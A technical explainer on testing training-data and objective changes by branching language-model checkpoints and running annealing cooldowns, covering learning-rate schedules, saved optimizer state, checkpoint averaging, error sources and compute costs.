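# Branching from checkpoints and annealing runs as substitutes for training from scratch

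## What a partial run is and what it replaces

A partial run is language-model training that starts from a saved copy of a partly trained model rather than from scratch. Researchers use partial runs to test changes to a model's training data or training objective. Testing a change directly takes two complete training runs, one with the change and one without, which few groups can afford. With partial runs, researchers do most of the training once, then start several short continuations from the same saved copy and compare them. This can cut the cost by up to a factor of ten. The results sometimes differ from those of two complete runs, and the size of the difference depends a good deal on what the researchers want to know.

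### The stages of training and what a checkpoint holds

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they start with a network whose weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) are random and train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A token is a word or part of one, and developers measure training text in tokens, so 500B means 500 billion tokens. Pretraining produces what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a base model, which generally isn't ready for practical use. Developers then make it useful through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

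Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, using a smaller and more selective mixture of data. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. That paper uses it for any phase between the two, usually one that is intermediate in length and blends more specialised text (code, mathematics, instructions) into general pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents.

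At each training step, the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, uses a batch of text to compute which way each weight should move, and the learning rate sets how far. The learning-rate schedule is the plan for that rate over the whole run: a short rise, a long stretch at a high or slowly falling value, and usually a cooldown at the end, in which the rate falls to zero or close to it. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports experiments in which the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, drops sharply once the rate starts to fall. A model tested just before its cooldown therefore looks worse than it will afterward. Midtraining and cooldown often coincide, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes midtraining as a restart on domain-specific data while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. A researcher can still change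 either one alone, because midtraining is a choice of data and cooldown is a choice of step size.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the model during training. The weights are enough to use the model, but continuing training as though nothing had interrupted it also requires the position in the data and the optimizer state. For the common optimizer Adam, that state means running averages of past gradients (the directions in which recent batches pushed each weight). In a fine-tuning study, *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), every branch starts with the same weights, Adam averages, step count and batch, and even the same state of the random-number generator.

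The trunk is the shared run up to the checkpoint. A branch is a continuation from that checkpoint with something changed, and the control branch is a continuation of the same length and schedule with nothing changed. A from-scratch run has the change in place from its first step.

### Forking and annealing

Two rather different experiments go by this general description, and people mix them up.

In a fork, the researcher returns to a checkpoint, changes something, and resumes training otherwise as before. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this. The researcher loads the checkpoint with its optimizer state, keeps the original learning-rate schedule and document order, and alters only the documents under study. They then train to the next checkpoint and compare the result with what the unaltered data produce. The paper's forks ran for only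 500 steps on a 1B-parameter model and 150 steps on a 7B-parameter model. One experiment replaced documents that mention both halves of a fact (such as "France" and "Paris") with unrelated documents, then tested whether the model still learned the fact. Identical reruns also differed from one another, but because everything else is held fixed, a difference larger than that noise comes from the edit. The same design works for a change of objective, where the researcher alters the loss function and leaves the documents unchanged.

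An annealing run is a way to judge a dataset. The researcher takes a checkpoint and continues training it on a mixture of the candidate data and replay data (text from the original pretraining mixture), lowering the learning rate to zero over some billions of tokens. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of 2.1B to 75B tokens with 10% candidate data and 90% replay. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a version with 30% new data. A microanneal is a very short annealing run that uses a few billion tokens for one data source.

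In practice, a fork and an annealing run need different controls. A fork follows the trunk's own schedule, so its control is the trunk, continued without the edit. An annealing run leaves that schedule, so the trunk's later checkpoints can't serve as a baseline, because they haven't cooled down. The researcher has to run a second anneal of the same length on replay data alone. Otherwise, they would credit the new dataset with the improvement that any model gets from a cooldown and some extra training. Ostapenko and colleagues subtract the results of such a run for this reason.

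Annealing is also an alternative to an older shortcut, which is to train very small models from scratch on each dataset and rank the datasets by the results. *Zyda-2* (2024), the report on a 5-trillion-token dataset, argues that small models show little difference between datasets on harder benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they score near chance. The *Zyda-2* comparisons instead took a 2.7B-parameter model that had already been trained on about 3 trillion tokens and scored well above chance, and annealed it for 40B tokens on each dataset. This gave a clear signal. The report adds that annealing needs not much more compute than training the small models, but this seems to understate the difference. Its own example of a small run is 300M parameters on 50B tokens, and multiplying parameters by tokens suggests that the anneal takes about seven times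 as much compute. Both take little compute compared with the original training on 3 trillion tokens.

### The branch effect and the full-run effect

Write $M$ for whatever the researcher measures on the finished model, such as accuracy on a benchmark or the share of test questions on which it picks a harmful action. The branch effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{branch}} = M(\text{changed branch}) - M(\text{control branch})$$

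and the full-run effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = M(\text{changed from-scratch run}) - M(\text{unchanged from-scratch run}).$$

The error of the substitute is the gap between them:

$$\varepsilon = \Delta_{\text{branch}} - \Delta_{\text{full}}.$$

Both quantities appear in the literature under other names. The "utility" that Ostapenko and colleagues assign to a dataset is a branch effect with the opposite sign, because their main metric, the Brier score, measures the error of predicted probabilities and is better when lower. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, also express an effect as the outcome with an intervention minus the outcome without it. They distinguish "controlled pretraining experiments", which start from scratch, from "continual pretraining experiments", which start from an intermediate checkpoint. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*,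 measured a full-run effect of a 36 percentage point drop in misaligned answers when they added documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout the training of a 6.9B-parameter model.

There is a useful simplification. Suppose the control branch is just the trunk carried on to its planned end. Then it is the same model as the unchanged from-scratch run, give or take hardware noise, and the two control terms cancel:

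$$\varepsilon = M(\text{changed branch}) - M(\text{changed from-scratch run}).$$

All of the error then comes from introducing the change late in training rather than at the start. A microanneal has a second source of error because its control is a model that stopped training early, so the researcher is also measuring the effect on a less trained model.

The error has five sources:

- Dose: a branch has room for less of the new data than a full run, unless the researcher raises its share of the mixture.
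- Recency: the new data come right before the measurement, with little training afterwards in which their effect could fade.
- Learning-rate phase: the same documents move the weights by different amounts when the rate is high, falling or nearly zero.
- Data the trunk has already seen: whatever went into the trunk stays in every branch, including text that the change would have taken out.
- Shared random seed: all branches inherit one random initialisation and one early data order, so ten branches are still a single draw of the trunk.

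In a late branch, the smaller dose and greater recency of the data generally bias the result in opposite directions. The models that Tice and colleagues branched late got about 500M tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a tenth of what the from-scratch models got. The smaller dose should shrink the effect, but data seen later in training also have more influence. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint noise to some of their training data as a watermark, and could detect the later watermarks more reliably. If a branch shows the same effect as a full run, the two errors may therefore have cancelled, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel again with a different dataset.

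The learning rate also matters, because a model may retain little of the data it sees late in training if the rate is by then close to zero. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) discusses a final phase that lasted about three optimizer steps, with the rate already vanishing, and argues that the model kept almost nothing from it. Comparisons between models at different points in their learning rate schedules can also mislead. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20B and 40B tokens of a 160B-token run with models trained for exactly 20B and 40B tokens, each through a full schedule, and the checkpoints were consistently worse. If the two kinds of run had also used different data, it would have been easy to attribute the gap to the data.

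The French-capital experiment suggests how much a branch may retain from data the trunk has already seen. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in the latest batch that mentioned both halves of a fact, but accuracy on those facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. One of several explanations they offer is that the model had already learned the facts from earlier batches.

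An experiment with one trunk has a sample size of one with respect to the seed, however many branches it has. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* has 160 branches from 40 saved states, all of which come from eight independently seeded runs. The study correctly averages within each seed before summarising and treats the sample size as eight.

### What one can ask of a partial run

Whether $\varepsilon$ matters at all depends on the question.

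A partial run directly measures the effect of adding data late in training, because the run itself adds the data late. A team choosing its midtraining mixture doesn't need to know the data's effect in a full run. The branch only needs to have the same length and schedule as the real midtraining stage and start from the same model, though even careful teams relax the last condition. Ettinger and colleagues tested whole candidate mixtures in runs of 100B tokens, the full length of their midtraining stage, but they started from earlier checkpoints than the one they finally used because pretraining was still going on.

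Which of two datasets is better is a question that sits on the border. For the length and position of the branch, the comparison is again a direct measurement. It becomes an extrapolation once the winner is to go into a longer run or a larger model. Here, though, the researcher needs only the sign of a difference, and that helps. If A and B are the two datasets, then

$$\Delta_{\text{branch}}^{A} - \Delta_{\text{branch}}^{B} = \left(\Delta_{\text{full}}^{A} - \Delta_{\text{full}}^{B}\right) + \left(\varepsilon_{A} - \varepsilon_{B}\right).$$

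Any error that A and B share cancels out when they are compared. The comparison ranks them wrongly only when their errors differ by more than the true gap, and in the opposite direction. For example, Ostapenko and colleagues found that machine-rephrased web text beat filtered web text in short anneals but lost to it in longer ones.

From a partial run, one can only extrapolate what the change would do if it were present throughout training. All five sources apply. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) study how to install beliefs in a model by training it on synthetic documents. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, they treat mixing the documents into pretraining as the faithful method and midtraining as "a close approximation". It may well be close, but confirming that requires training at least one changed model from scratch.

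The hardest question to answer with a partial run is what a model would be like had it never seen some data. A branch can leave documents out of its own portion of the training, but it can't remove them from the trunk. Researchers who want this answer generally train from scratch. Tice and colleagues ran a blocklist over their whole corpus, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data as discussing AI. They replaced the flagged documents with others from the same corpus and trained a model on the result from the first step. Nadkarni and colleagues cite a larger cut by Kandpal and colleagues in 2023, who removed 30% of a pretraining dataset before training again from scratch. The exception is data that appear only after the branch point. A fork that omits those data has never seen them, so researchers can measure the effect directly instead of extrapolating.

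### What it costs

Let a complete training take $T$ tokens, and suppose the researcher wants to test $N$ changes against one control. From scratch, the bill is

$$(N+1)\,T.$$

With a trunk of $s$ tokens and branches that run from there to the end, it is

$$s + (N+1)(T-s).$$

The difference is a saving of $N \cdot s$ tokens, because each of the $N$ changes no longer needs its own $s$-token trunk.

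Take $T$ = 550B, $s$ = 500B and $N$ = 8, the token counts of the models that Tice and colleagues trained (500B of pretraining and 50B of midtraining). They put one such run at about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 hour at $2. If every token costs the same, then:

| Design | Tokens | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine runs from scratch | 4,950B | 180,000 | $360,000 |
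| One new trunk and nine branches | 950B | 34,500 | $69,000 |
| Nine branches from an existing trunk | 450B | 16,400 | $33,000 |

The last row is realistic, because Ettinger and colleagues released all of their intermediate checkpoints, and Tice and colleagues took their baseline's pretraining from an earlier project. Each further change then takes 50B tokens of training, or about 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 550B tokens from scratch. The true number of GPU hours is probably somewhat higher, because midtraining in these models uses passages of up to 16,384 tokens instead of 2,048, and long passages take more compute per token.

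All of this depends on the branch point. Moving it back to the middle of the run, $s$ = 275B, raises the total with a new trunk from 950B to 2,750B tokens, but it lets each branch train on more of the new data after seeing less of the old.

The same accounting applies when an experiment varies the length of training. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* applies it to Chinchilla, a well-known set of experiments on how model size and training length trade off. If each model size needs results at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, separate runs total 70 tokens per parameter. One run to 25, plus a 10% cooldown branched off for each of the three shorter lengths, totals 25 + 4.5 = 29.5. The paper estimates that this would reduce the compute for the whole suite from 5.59 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to 2.36 × 10²³.

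Another way to save compute is to combine many experiments in one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into a single from-scratch run of 210B tokens, changing 1.8% of the data in total, and used an already released model as the control. This requires only one run however many experiments it includes. Most of the inserted data are spread across the whole of training, so the usual concerns about recency mostly don't apply. However, the experiments may interfere with one another, so Bordt and Pawelczyk check for interference beforehand with short branches from a checkpoint. They recommend the approach for small edits with precisely measurable outcomes.

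None of these figures includes post-training, and for alignment work that is a serious omission. If what matters is how the finished assistant behaves, every branch has to go through post-training before anyone can measure it, as Nutter and colleagues stress. With $P$ for the cost of one post-training, in the same units, the formula becomes

$$s + (N+1)(T-s+P),$$

and $P$ can be the largest term in the bracket. For the 32B Olmo 3 model, midtraining took about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs, including the evaluations. Post-training took about nine days, though that covers repeated attempts at each stage to find good settings. Nutter and colleagues propose to skip the repetition: train the base model on the new documents, take the resulting change in its weights, and add that change to an assistant that has already been through post-training. They call this grafting. It brings the cost of each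 change down to a single fine-tuning run, and it puts a second approximation on top of the first.

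## Preparing the shared run: learning rate and saved state

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from a finished shorter model, even when both have seen the same number of tokens. The scores from the *EvoLM* comparison described earlier illustrate the gap. The language tasks are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The mathematics problems come from the two easiest levels of the MATH benchmark, and each model went through one pass of fine-tuning on 100,000 examples before attempting them. All figures are percentages.

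| Model | Language tasks | Level 1, one try | Level 1, 16 tries | Level 2, one try | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20B, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40B, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40B, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The gap on the language tasks is about a third of a percentage point, which could easily be noise. The one-try columns are noisy too, since the two 20B models solved 12 and 11 of the 437 Level 1 test problems. With sixteen tries the gap is harder to dismiss. At 40B tokens the complete run solved nearly twice as many Level 1 problems as the checkpoint, and the 40B checkpoint did worse in every mathematics column than the complete 20B run, which was trained on half the data. *EvoLM* attributes this to the checkpoints missing the fall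 in the learning rate and some repetition of data.

The obvious remedy is to give the checkpoint its own cooldown. How well this works depends on the learning rate schedule the shared run followed up to that point.

### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

For years the default was the cosine schedule, in which the rate follows half a cosine wave down from its peak:

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

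Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ the planned length of the run and $\eta_{\max}$ the peak rate. In practice a short warmup comes first, and the curve often stops at 10% of the peak instead of zero. Because $T$ is in the formula, the rate at every step depends on the planned length. At the 40B mark of a run planned for 160B tokens, the rate is still 85% of its peak, while in a run planned for 40B it has reached zero. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this on a model of 36M parameters. At 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, the cosine schedule planned for exactly that length always gave the lowest loss.

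A researcher can still branch off a cosine run halfway and cool down from there. But branches from two different checkpoints start at different learning rates, as well as after different amounts of training.

The alternative keeps the rate flat for most of the run. Hu, Tu and colleagues named it warmup-stable-decay, or WSD:

$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,t/W & t<W\\ \eta_{\max} & W\le t\le T-D\\ \eta_{\max}\,f\!\left(\dfrac{t-(T-D)}{D}\right) & t>T-D\end{cases}$$

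$W$ is the length of the warmup, $D$ the length of the cooldown, and $f$ a function that falls from 1 to 0. The learning rate in the constant phase does not depend on $T$, so researchers don't need to decide in advance when the run will end. This makes the constant phase a natural shared trunk. A researcher can take any checkpoint from it, cool it down to get a finished model, then return to the same checkpoint and continue training at the constant rate.

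### How a cooled branch compares with a separate run

On unchanged data, a branch that cools down from a constant-rate trunk is the same model as a from-scratch WSD run of that length, so the two don't need to be compared. It wasn't obvious whether the branch would be as good as a cosine run planned for that length from the start, which is what most developers would otherwise have trained.

In 2024 two groups found that a cooldown from a constant learning rate can match a cosine schedule. Hu, Tu and colleagues branched cooldowns off their 36M model at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, and the loss dropped to the cosine result or below it. A cooldown over 10% of the tokens was enough, but one over 2.5% was too short. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, tested a larger 210M model with a linear cooldown over the last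 20% of steps. The best WSD and best cosine runs matched almost perfectly at several lengths. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak, so a shared run that copies its peak from a cosine recipe probably has too high a learning rate.

Hägele and colleagues also trained eight model sizes from 33M to 360M, each once at a constant learning rate, and cooled each run down at three points. The 24 results had nearly the same loss as 24 matching cosine runs trained from scratch. At 1B parameters and 100B tokens, the average score over eight benchmarks was 46.20 with a linear cooldown, 46.26 with a cosine that ended at 10% of its peak rate and 45.88 with a cosine that ended at zero. At 460B tokens, the cooldowns scored between 47.84 and 47.98, and the cosine scored 48.03. These differences are too small to mean much, because the larger benchmarks were cut to 1,000 questions each.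 At 8B parameters, there was only one pair of runs, which matched in loss but lasted 12B tokens, very short for a model that size.

This is the easiest case for a branch because the data do not change. It supports the claim that the control branch is as good as an unchanged from-scratch run of the same length, but it addresses only one of the five sources of error, the learning-rate phase.

### Shape and length of the cooldown

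A linear cooldown has $f(u)=1-u$, where $u$ is the fraction of the cooldown completed. Hägele and colleagues found that another shape did consistently better:

$$f(u)=1-\sqrt{u}$$

This cooldown lowers the learning rate quickly at first, then more slowly. A quarter of the way through, the rate is at 50% of the trunk's value, compared with 75% for a linear cooldown. The benefit of a longer cooldown levelled off at around 20% of all steps. Long runs need a smaller share. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched cosine.

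*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) examines why the shape of the cooldown matters. They took one 210M trunk and, for each shape, ran the cooldown several times with the same data in different orders. They then averaged the weights of the resulting models and split the loss into two parts, bias and variance. Bias is how far the averaged model falls short of a reference model with longer training. Variance is how much worse the individual models are, on average, than the averaged one. Shapes that keep the rate high for longer have low bias and high variance, and shapes that cut it early have the reverse. The square-root shape does well because it balances the two, but so does a simpler shape that drops at once to 70% of the trunk's rate and then falls in a straight line, and Dremov and colleagues conclude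 that there is nothing special about the square root.

They also found that a higher $\beta_2$, an Adam setting explained below, consistently helped during the cooldown, and that tuning Adam's settings mattered about as much as choosing the cooldown's shape. In a dataset comparison, if the changed branch and the control branch differ in cooldown shape, length or optimizer settings, the difference in loss may have nothing to do with the data.

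*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) resumes from the constant-phase checkpoint and lowers the learning rate to zero with the square-root shape. It keeps the same batch size, weight decay and Adam settings, and adds no new warmup. Its cooldown lasts about 20% as many steps as the constant phase, or about a sixth of the total, which is slightly shorter than the 20% of the total used by Hägele and colleagues. Some papers report cooldown length as a fraction of the constant phase and others as a fraction of the total.

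The best constant learning rate depends on the length of the run, but a trunk uses one rate for branches of different lengths. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) derive that the best peak rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. To test this, they tuned the rate for 50,000 steps on models of 124M and 210M parameters, then extended the runs to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. Cutting the rate after step 40,000, to 52.5% of its value for the shorter extension and 37.5% for the longer, lowered the final loss by around 0.01 compared with leaving it unchanged. They estimate that matching this improvement without the cut would take 6 to 7% more training. A much longer cooldown, over 60% of the 100,000 steps, lowered the loss even more.

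A slightly wrong learning rate hardly affects a comparison between two branches from the same checkpoint, because both inherit it. But when one branch starts from an early checkpoint and the other from a late one, the schedule alone can produce a difference of 0.01 in loss.

### Why the loss falls

Part of the explanation is simple. Each step uses a random batch of text, so its direction is partly noise. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work through the smallest possible case, a single weight $x$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, whose minimum is at zero. A training step gives

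$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,x_t-\eta\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second knocks it away again. At a constant rate the two come into balance, and the average loss settles at

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta a)}$$

above the minimum. More steps at the same rate won't remove this excess. A lower rate will, roughly in proportion.

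This explains the drop, but not why it helps to keep the rate high until then. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known answer, which pictures the loss as a "river valley" with steep hillsides and a river sloping gently along the bottom. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points in the direction where the surface is flattest. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the hillsides but moves quickly downstream. Its loss looks poor because it is usually some way up a slope. The cooldown lets it settle near the river, and the loss then reflects the progress it has already made.

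Several observations fit the river-valley picture of the loss landscape. When Wen and colleagues blended the weights of two constant-phase checkpoints in varying proportions, the loss dipped in between, as it would across a valley, but it fell smoothly between two checkpoints from the cooldown. Hägele and colleagues saw the same smooth fall between a checkpoint before the cooldown and one after it. In a 0.2B model, Hu, Tu and colleagues found that successive gradients mostly began to point in similar directions once the learning rate started to fall. Dremov and colleagues plotted the landscape during the cooldown and also interpreted it as a river valley.

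Even so, Wen and colleagues are right to call it a conjecture. Their proofs assume a river that is a single curve and bends slowly, and nobody has shown that a model with billions of weights has one. A plain bowl would also produce a dip between two noisy checkpoints. They suggest where the valley might come from, using a toy model that predicts each token only from the one before. In that model, nearly certain continuations (such as facts) form the river, and continuations with many plausible options form the hillsides. This is suggestive, but the toy model is much simpler than a real language model.

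Schaipp and colleagues get by without a valley. They start from a known upper bound on the loss for convex problems, meaning bowl-shaped ones with no false minima, under plain stochastic gradient descent. With a constant rate, the distance from the best possible loss after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{R\,G}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}},\qquad H_{T-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{T-1},$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. The sum $H_{T-1}$ grows like the logarithm of $T$, so the square root is about 3.5 at 50,000 steps and keeps creeping upwards. A cooldown over a fixed share of the run removes the logarithm, and all of the improvement comes during the cooldown itself. Plotted step by step, the bound has the same sudden drop as the loss curve of a real 210M model.

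There is no good reason to expect the convex theory to fit language models. Training them is not a convex problem, developers use Adam, and Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain the agreement. But their theory predicted that the best learning rate for a decay over the whole run would be about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown, and a sweep on a 124M model matched this almost exactly. The drop in loss also appears in a convex problem with two variables, so it doesn't depend on an unusual loss landscape. However, the evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because three of them share an author, Hägele, and rely mainly on small models and the same dataset, SlimPajama.

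### What to save

Anyone who plans to branch should save checkpoints from the constant phase, before any cooldown, with the following in each:

- the weights, in the precision used for training;
- the optimizer's running averages and its step count;
- the position in the data, including the seed that fixed the shuffling, so that a branch neither repeats nor skips text by accident;
- the state of every random-number generator, on every machine;
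- the learning-rate schedule and the batch size.

Adam's running averages take up most of a full checkpoint. Adam keeps two for each weight, so at four bytes per number, a full checkpoint of a 7B model needs about 84 GB, compared with 28 GB for the weights alone. This difference tempts people to leave the averages out.

What they would lose follows from how Adam works. For each weight, with $g_t$ the current gradient, it maintains

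$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

and moves the weight by $\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, leaving aside small corrections. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, describes these averages as a compressed summary of past gradients that reaches back about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.95, that is 10 and 20 steps. A reset therefore discards little history, and the averages fill up again within some tens of steps.

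On the first step after a reset, both averages contain a single batch. With Adam's usual correction for empty averages, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is then plus or minus one for every weight, so every weight moves by the full learning rate. In normal training, $m_t$ averages about ten gradients that partly cancel. If the gradients were pure noise, the typical move would be about 0.23 of the learning rate, so the first step after a reset could be roughly four times too large. A short warmup reduces this effect, so a branch without saved averages needs one and a branch with them does not. With or without a warmup, the control branch must go through the same reset, because the unbroken trunk is no longer a fair baseline.

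Resetting the optimizer's momentum occasionally helps. Xu describes an optimizer called SPAM that does this at intervals, because one abnormal gradient can distort the averages long after its batch has passed. Wen and colleagues found that the exact length of the cooldown made little difference near 10%, provided that it didn't begin shortly after a spike in the loss, so a checkpoint taken just after a spike is a poor branch point.

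Batch size belongs on the list because the optimizer's averages decay per step rather than per token. If a branch doubles the batch size, the same $\beta$ averages over twice as many tokens, so the optimizer behaves differently even though its settings are unchanged.

### Starting from a model that has already cooled down

Many models are released only in their final state, after the learning rate has decayed, and often without the optimizer state. A branch from such a model can keep the learning rate low and learn little from the new data, or raise it again, which is called re-warming.

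Hägele and colleagues report that re-warming the learning rate at the end of a cosine run causes loss spikes, and that training recovers from them slowly. They also cite earlier work that found that re-warming causes forgetting. They recommend going back to a checkpoint from before the cooldown.

Wen and colleagues disagree in part. In their experiments, raising the rate after a short WSD cooldown did no comparable harm, and they suggest that the harm comes from the cosine schedule's long decline rather than the sudden increase. Their own method therefore resumes from the cooled model at the full rate instead of returning to the trunk after each cooldown, so that the tokens spent on the cooldown aren't wasted. On models of 0.1B to 1.2B parameters, with finished models needed at 50B, 100B and 200B tokens, this method beat ordinary WSD for the same total compute and came close to separate,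 tuned cosine runs. The data stayed much the same throughout, so the result is only weak evidence about re-warming onto a very different mixture.

A checkpoint from the constant learning rate phase is the best start, a model that has been through a short cooldown is probably usable, and the end of a long cosine run is the one to avoid. If no other checkpoint is available, the control branch has to repeat the re-warming step for step, and the comparison may still be biased. If re-warming makes the model forget some of its original training, a candidate dataset that resembles the original data will reverse that forgetting and look better than it would have in an undisturbed run.

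### Averaging checkpoints instead

A cooldown has to be run again for every checkpoint someone wants to evaluate. Averaging the weights of several late checkpoints costs almost nothing, and it also cancels some of the noise. *WSM* (2025), a paper on merging checkpoints, sets out how closely the two are related. Take checkpoints $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ from a constant-rate run, let $u_i$ be the change in the weights from $\theta_{i-1}$ to $\theta_i$, and average them with weights $c_j$ that add up to one:

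$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_j=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j.$$

Later parameter updates are present in fewer of the averaged checkpoints, so they contribute less to the average, as if the learning rate had been falling. Equal weights $c_j$ imitate a linear cooldown, and other choices of $c_j$ imitate a cosine or the square-root shape.

Averaging the weights from a constant-rate run only partly imitates a cooldown. In a real cooldown, the weights fluctuate less with each step, and each gradient is computed at those steadier weights. The average relies entirely on gradients computed while the weights were still bouncing around. Hu, Chen and colleagues construct a one-variable problem in which the average of a constant-rate run settles slightly away from the minimum, however long the run lasts.

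Averaging also fell short of a cooldown on language models. With the 210M model of Hägele and colleagues, averaging over windows of up to 2,500 steps improved the loss a great deal but did not match the cooldown, and the results were somewhat short of it across the models from 33M to 360M. Hu, Chen and colleagues branched five cooldowns off one trunk of a 675M-parameter image generator, and averaging improved all five. At the branch that ended at step 400,000, the error score (lower is better) was 9.49 with a cooldown alone, 9.21 with averaging alone and 9.12 with both. At one of the other four branches, the combination did worse than averaging alone. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that averaging helps more at higher learning rates, which fits because a cooled model has less noise left to cancel.

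Developers also average the final checkpoints of several cooldowns. Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns from one shared run, each on a separate portion of data. The averaged model performed better than any of the four, but worse than one longer run on all the same data.

Some released models are averages of several checkpoints. *Puro-2B* (2026) stopped lowering the learning rate partway through the decay and used the plain mean of six checkpoints from the last 469 steps as its final weights. It averaged only the weights, so a branch from the released model has no matching optimizer state to load and must start with a fresh one.

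Schedule-free training also averages weights, but it is a different optimizer, and a researcher can't apply it to a finished trunk. It computes gradients at a mixture of the current weights and their running average. According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the method performs extremely poorly without this mixing, while ordinary averaging works on the late part of any run. Hägele and colleagues tried an earlier version of schedule-free training on their 210M model, and the cooldown matched or beat it.

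Averaging checkpoints takes little compute and shows a trunk's progress between cooldowns. It doesn't make an uncooled branch comparable with a cooled one. If one branch is an average, the control has to be an average of the same number of checkpoints over the same window.

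## Running an annealing test on candidate data

A team that has saved a good checkpoint can use annealing runs to decide which datasets belong in its training mixture. Published tests differ in the checkpoint they start from, the share of new data and the run they compare against, and the meaning of a score depends largely on these choices.

### The procedure

1. Choose the checkpoint. It should come from before any cooldown, and the model should already score well above chance on the benchmarks of interest. A model near the size of the final one is safer, because the Llama 3 developers found that annealing on maths data helped their 8B model a lot and their 405B model hardly at all.
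2. Set the shares of new and replay data. Published tests give the new data anything from 10% to about 50%. Whatever its share, it pushes out the same amount of replay data, so the test measures the value of the new data minus the value of what it displaced.
3. Fix the token budget. A few billion tokens can reveal a large effect, and small effects need more. Multiplying the budget by the share shows how often the data will repeat: at 30% of 10B tokens, a 500M-token dataset appears six times.
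4. Lower the learning rate to zero over exactly that budget. A team that stops a 50B-token linear cooldown after 5B tokens is still at 90% of the starting rate, and its model hasn't cooled.
5. Run the control branch on replay data alone.
6. Evaluate every branch on questions that played no part in choosing the data or the settings, and check that the candidate data don't contain those questions.

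The control takes as much compute as any other branch and tests no new data, but leaving it out can be misleading, as one comparison in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* shows. The team annealed a 7B checkpoint for 50B tokens on each of several mixtures, one of which was just more pretraining data. The maths column below is accuracy on 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

| Branch | Multiple-choice tasks | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
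|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, no anneal | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Control: pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text, reference works, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The new mixture scored 6.1 points higher than the checkpoint on the multiple-choice tasks. The control gained 4.4 points without any new data, so the branch effect is 1.7 points. On MMLU, the new mixture gained 3.3 points and the control gained 2.0. The control's score fell slightly on the maths questions, so the whole gain there came from the new data. Because the benefit of a cooldown varies this much between benchmarks, a team cannot subtract a fixed correction instead of running the control.

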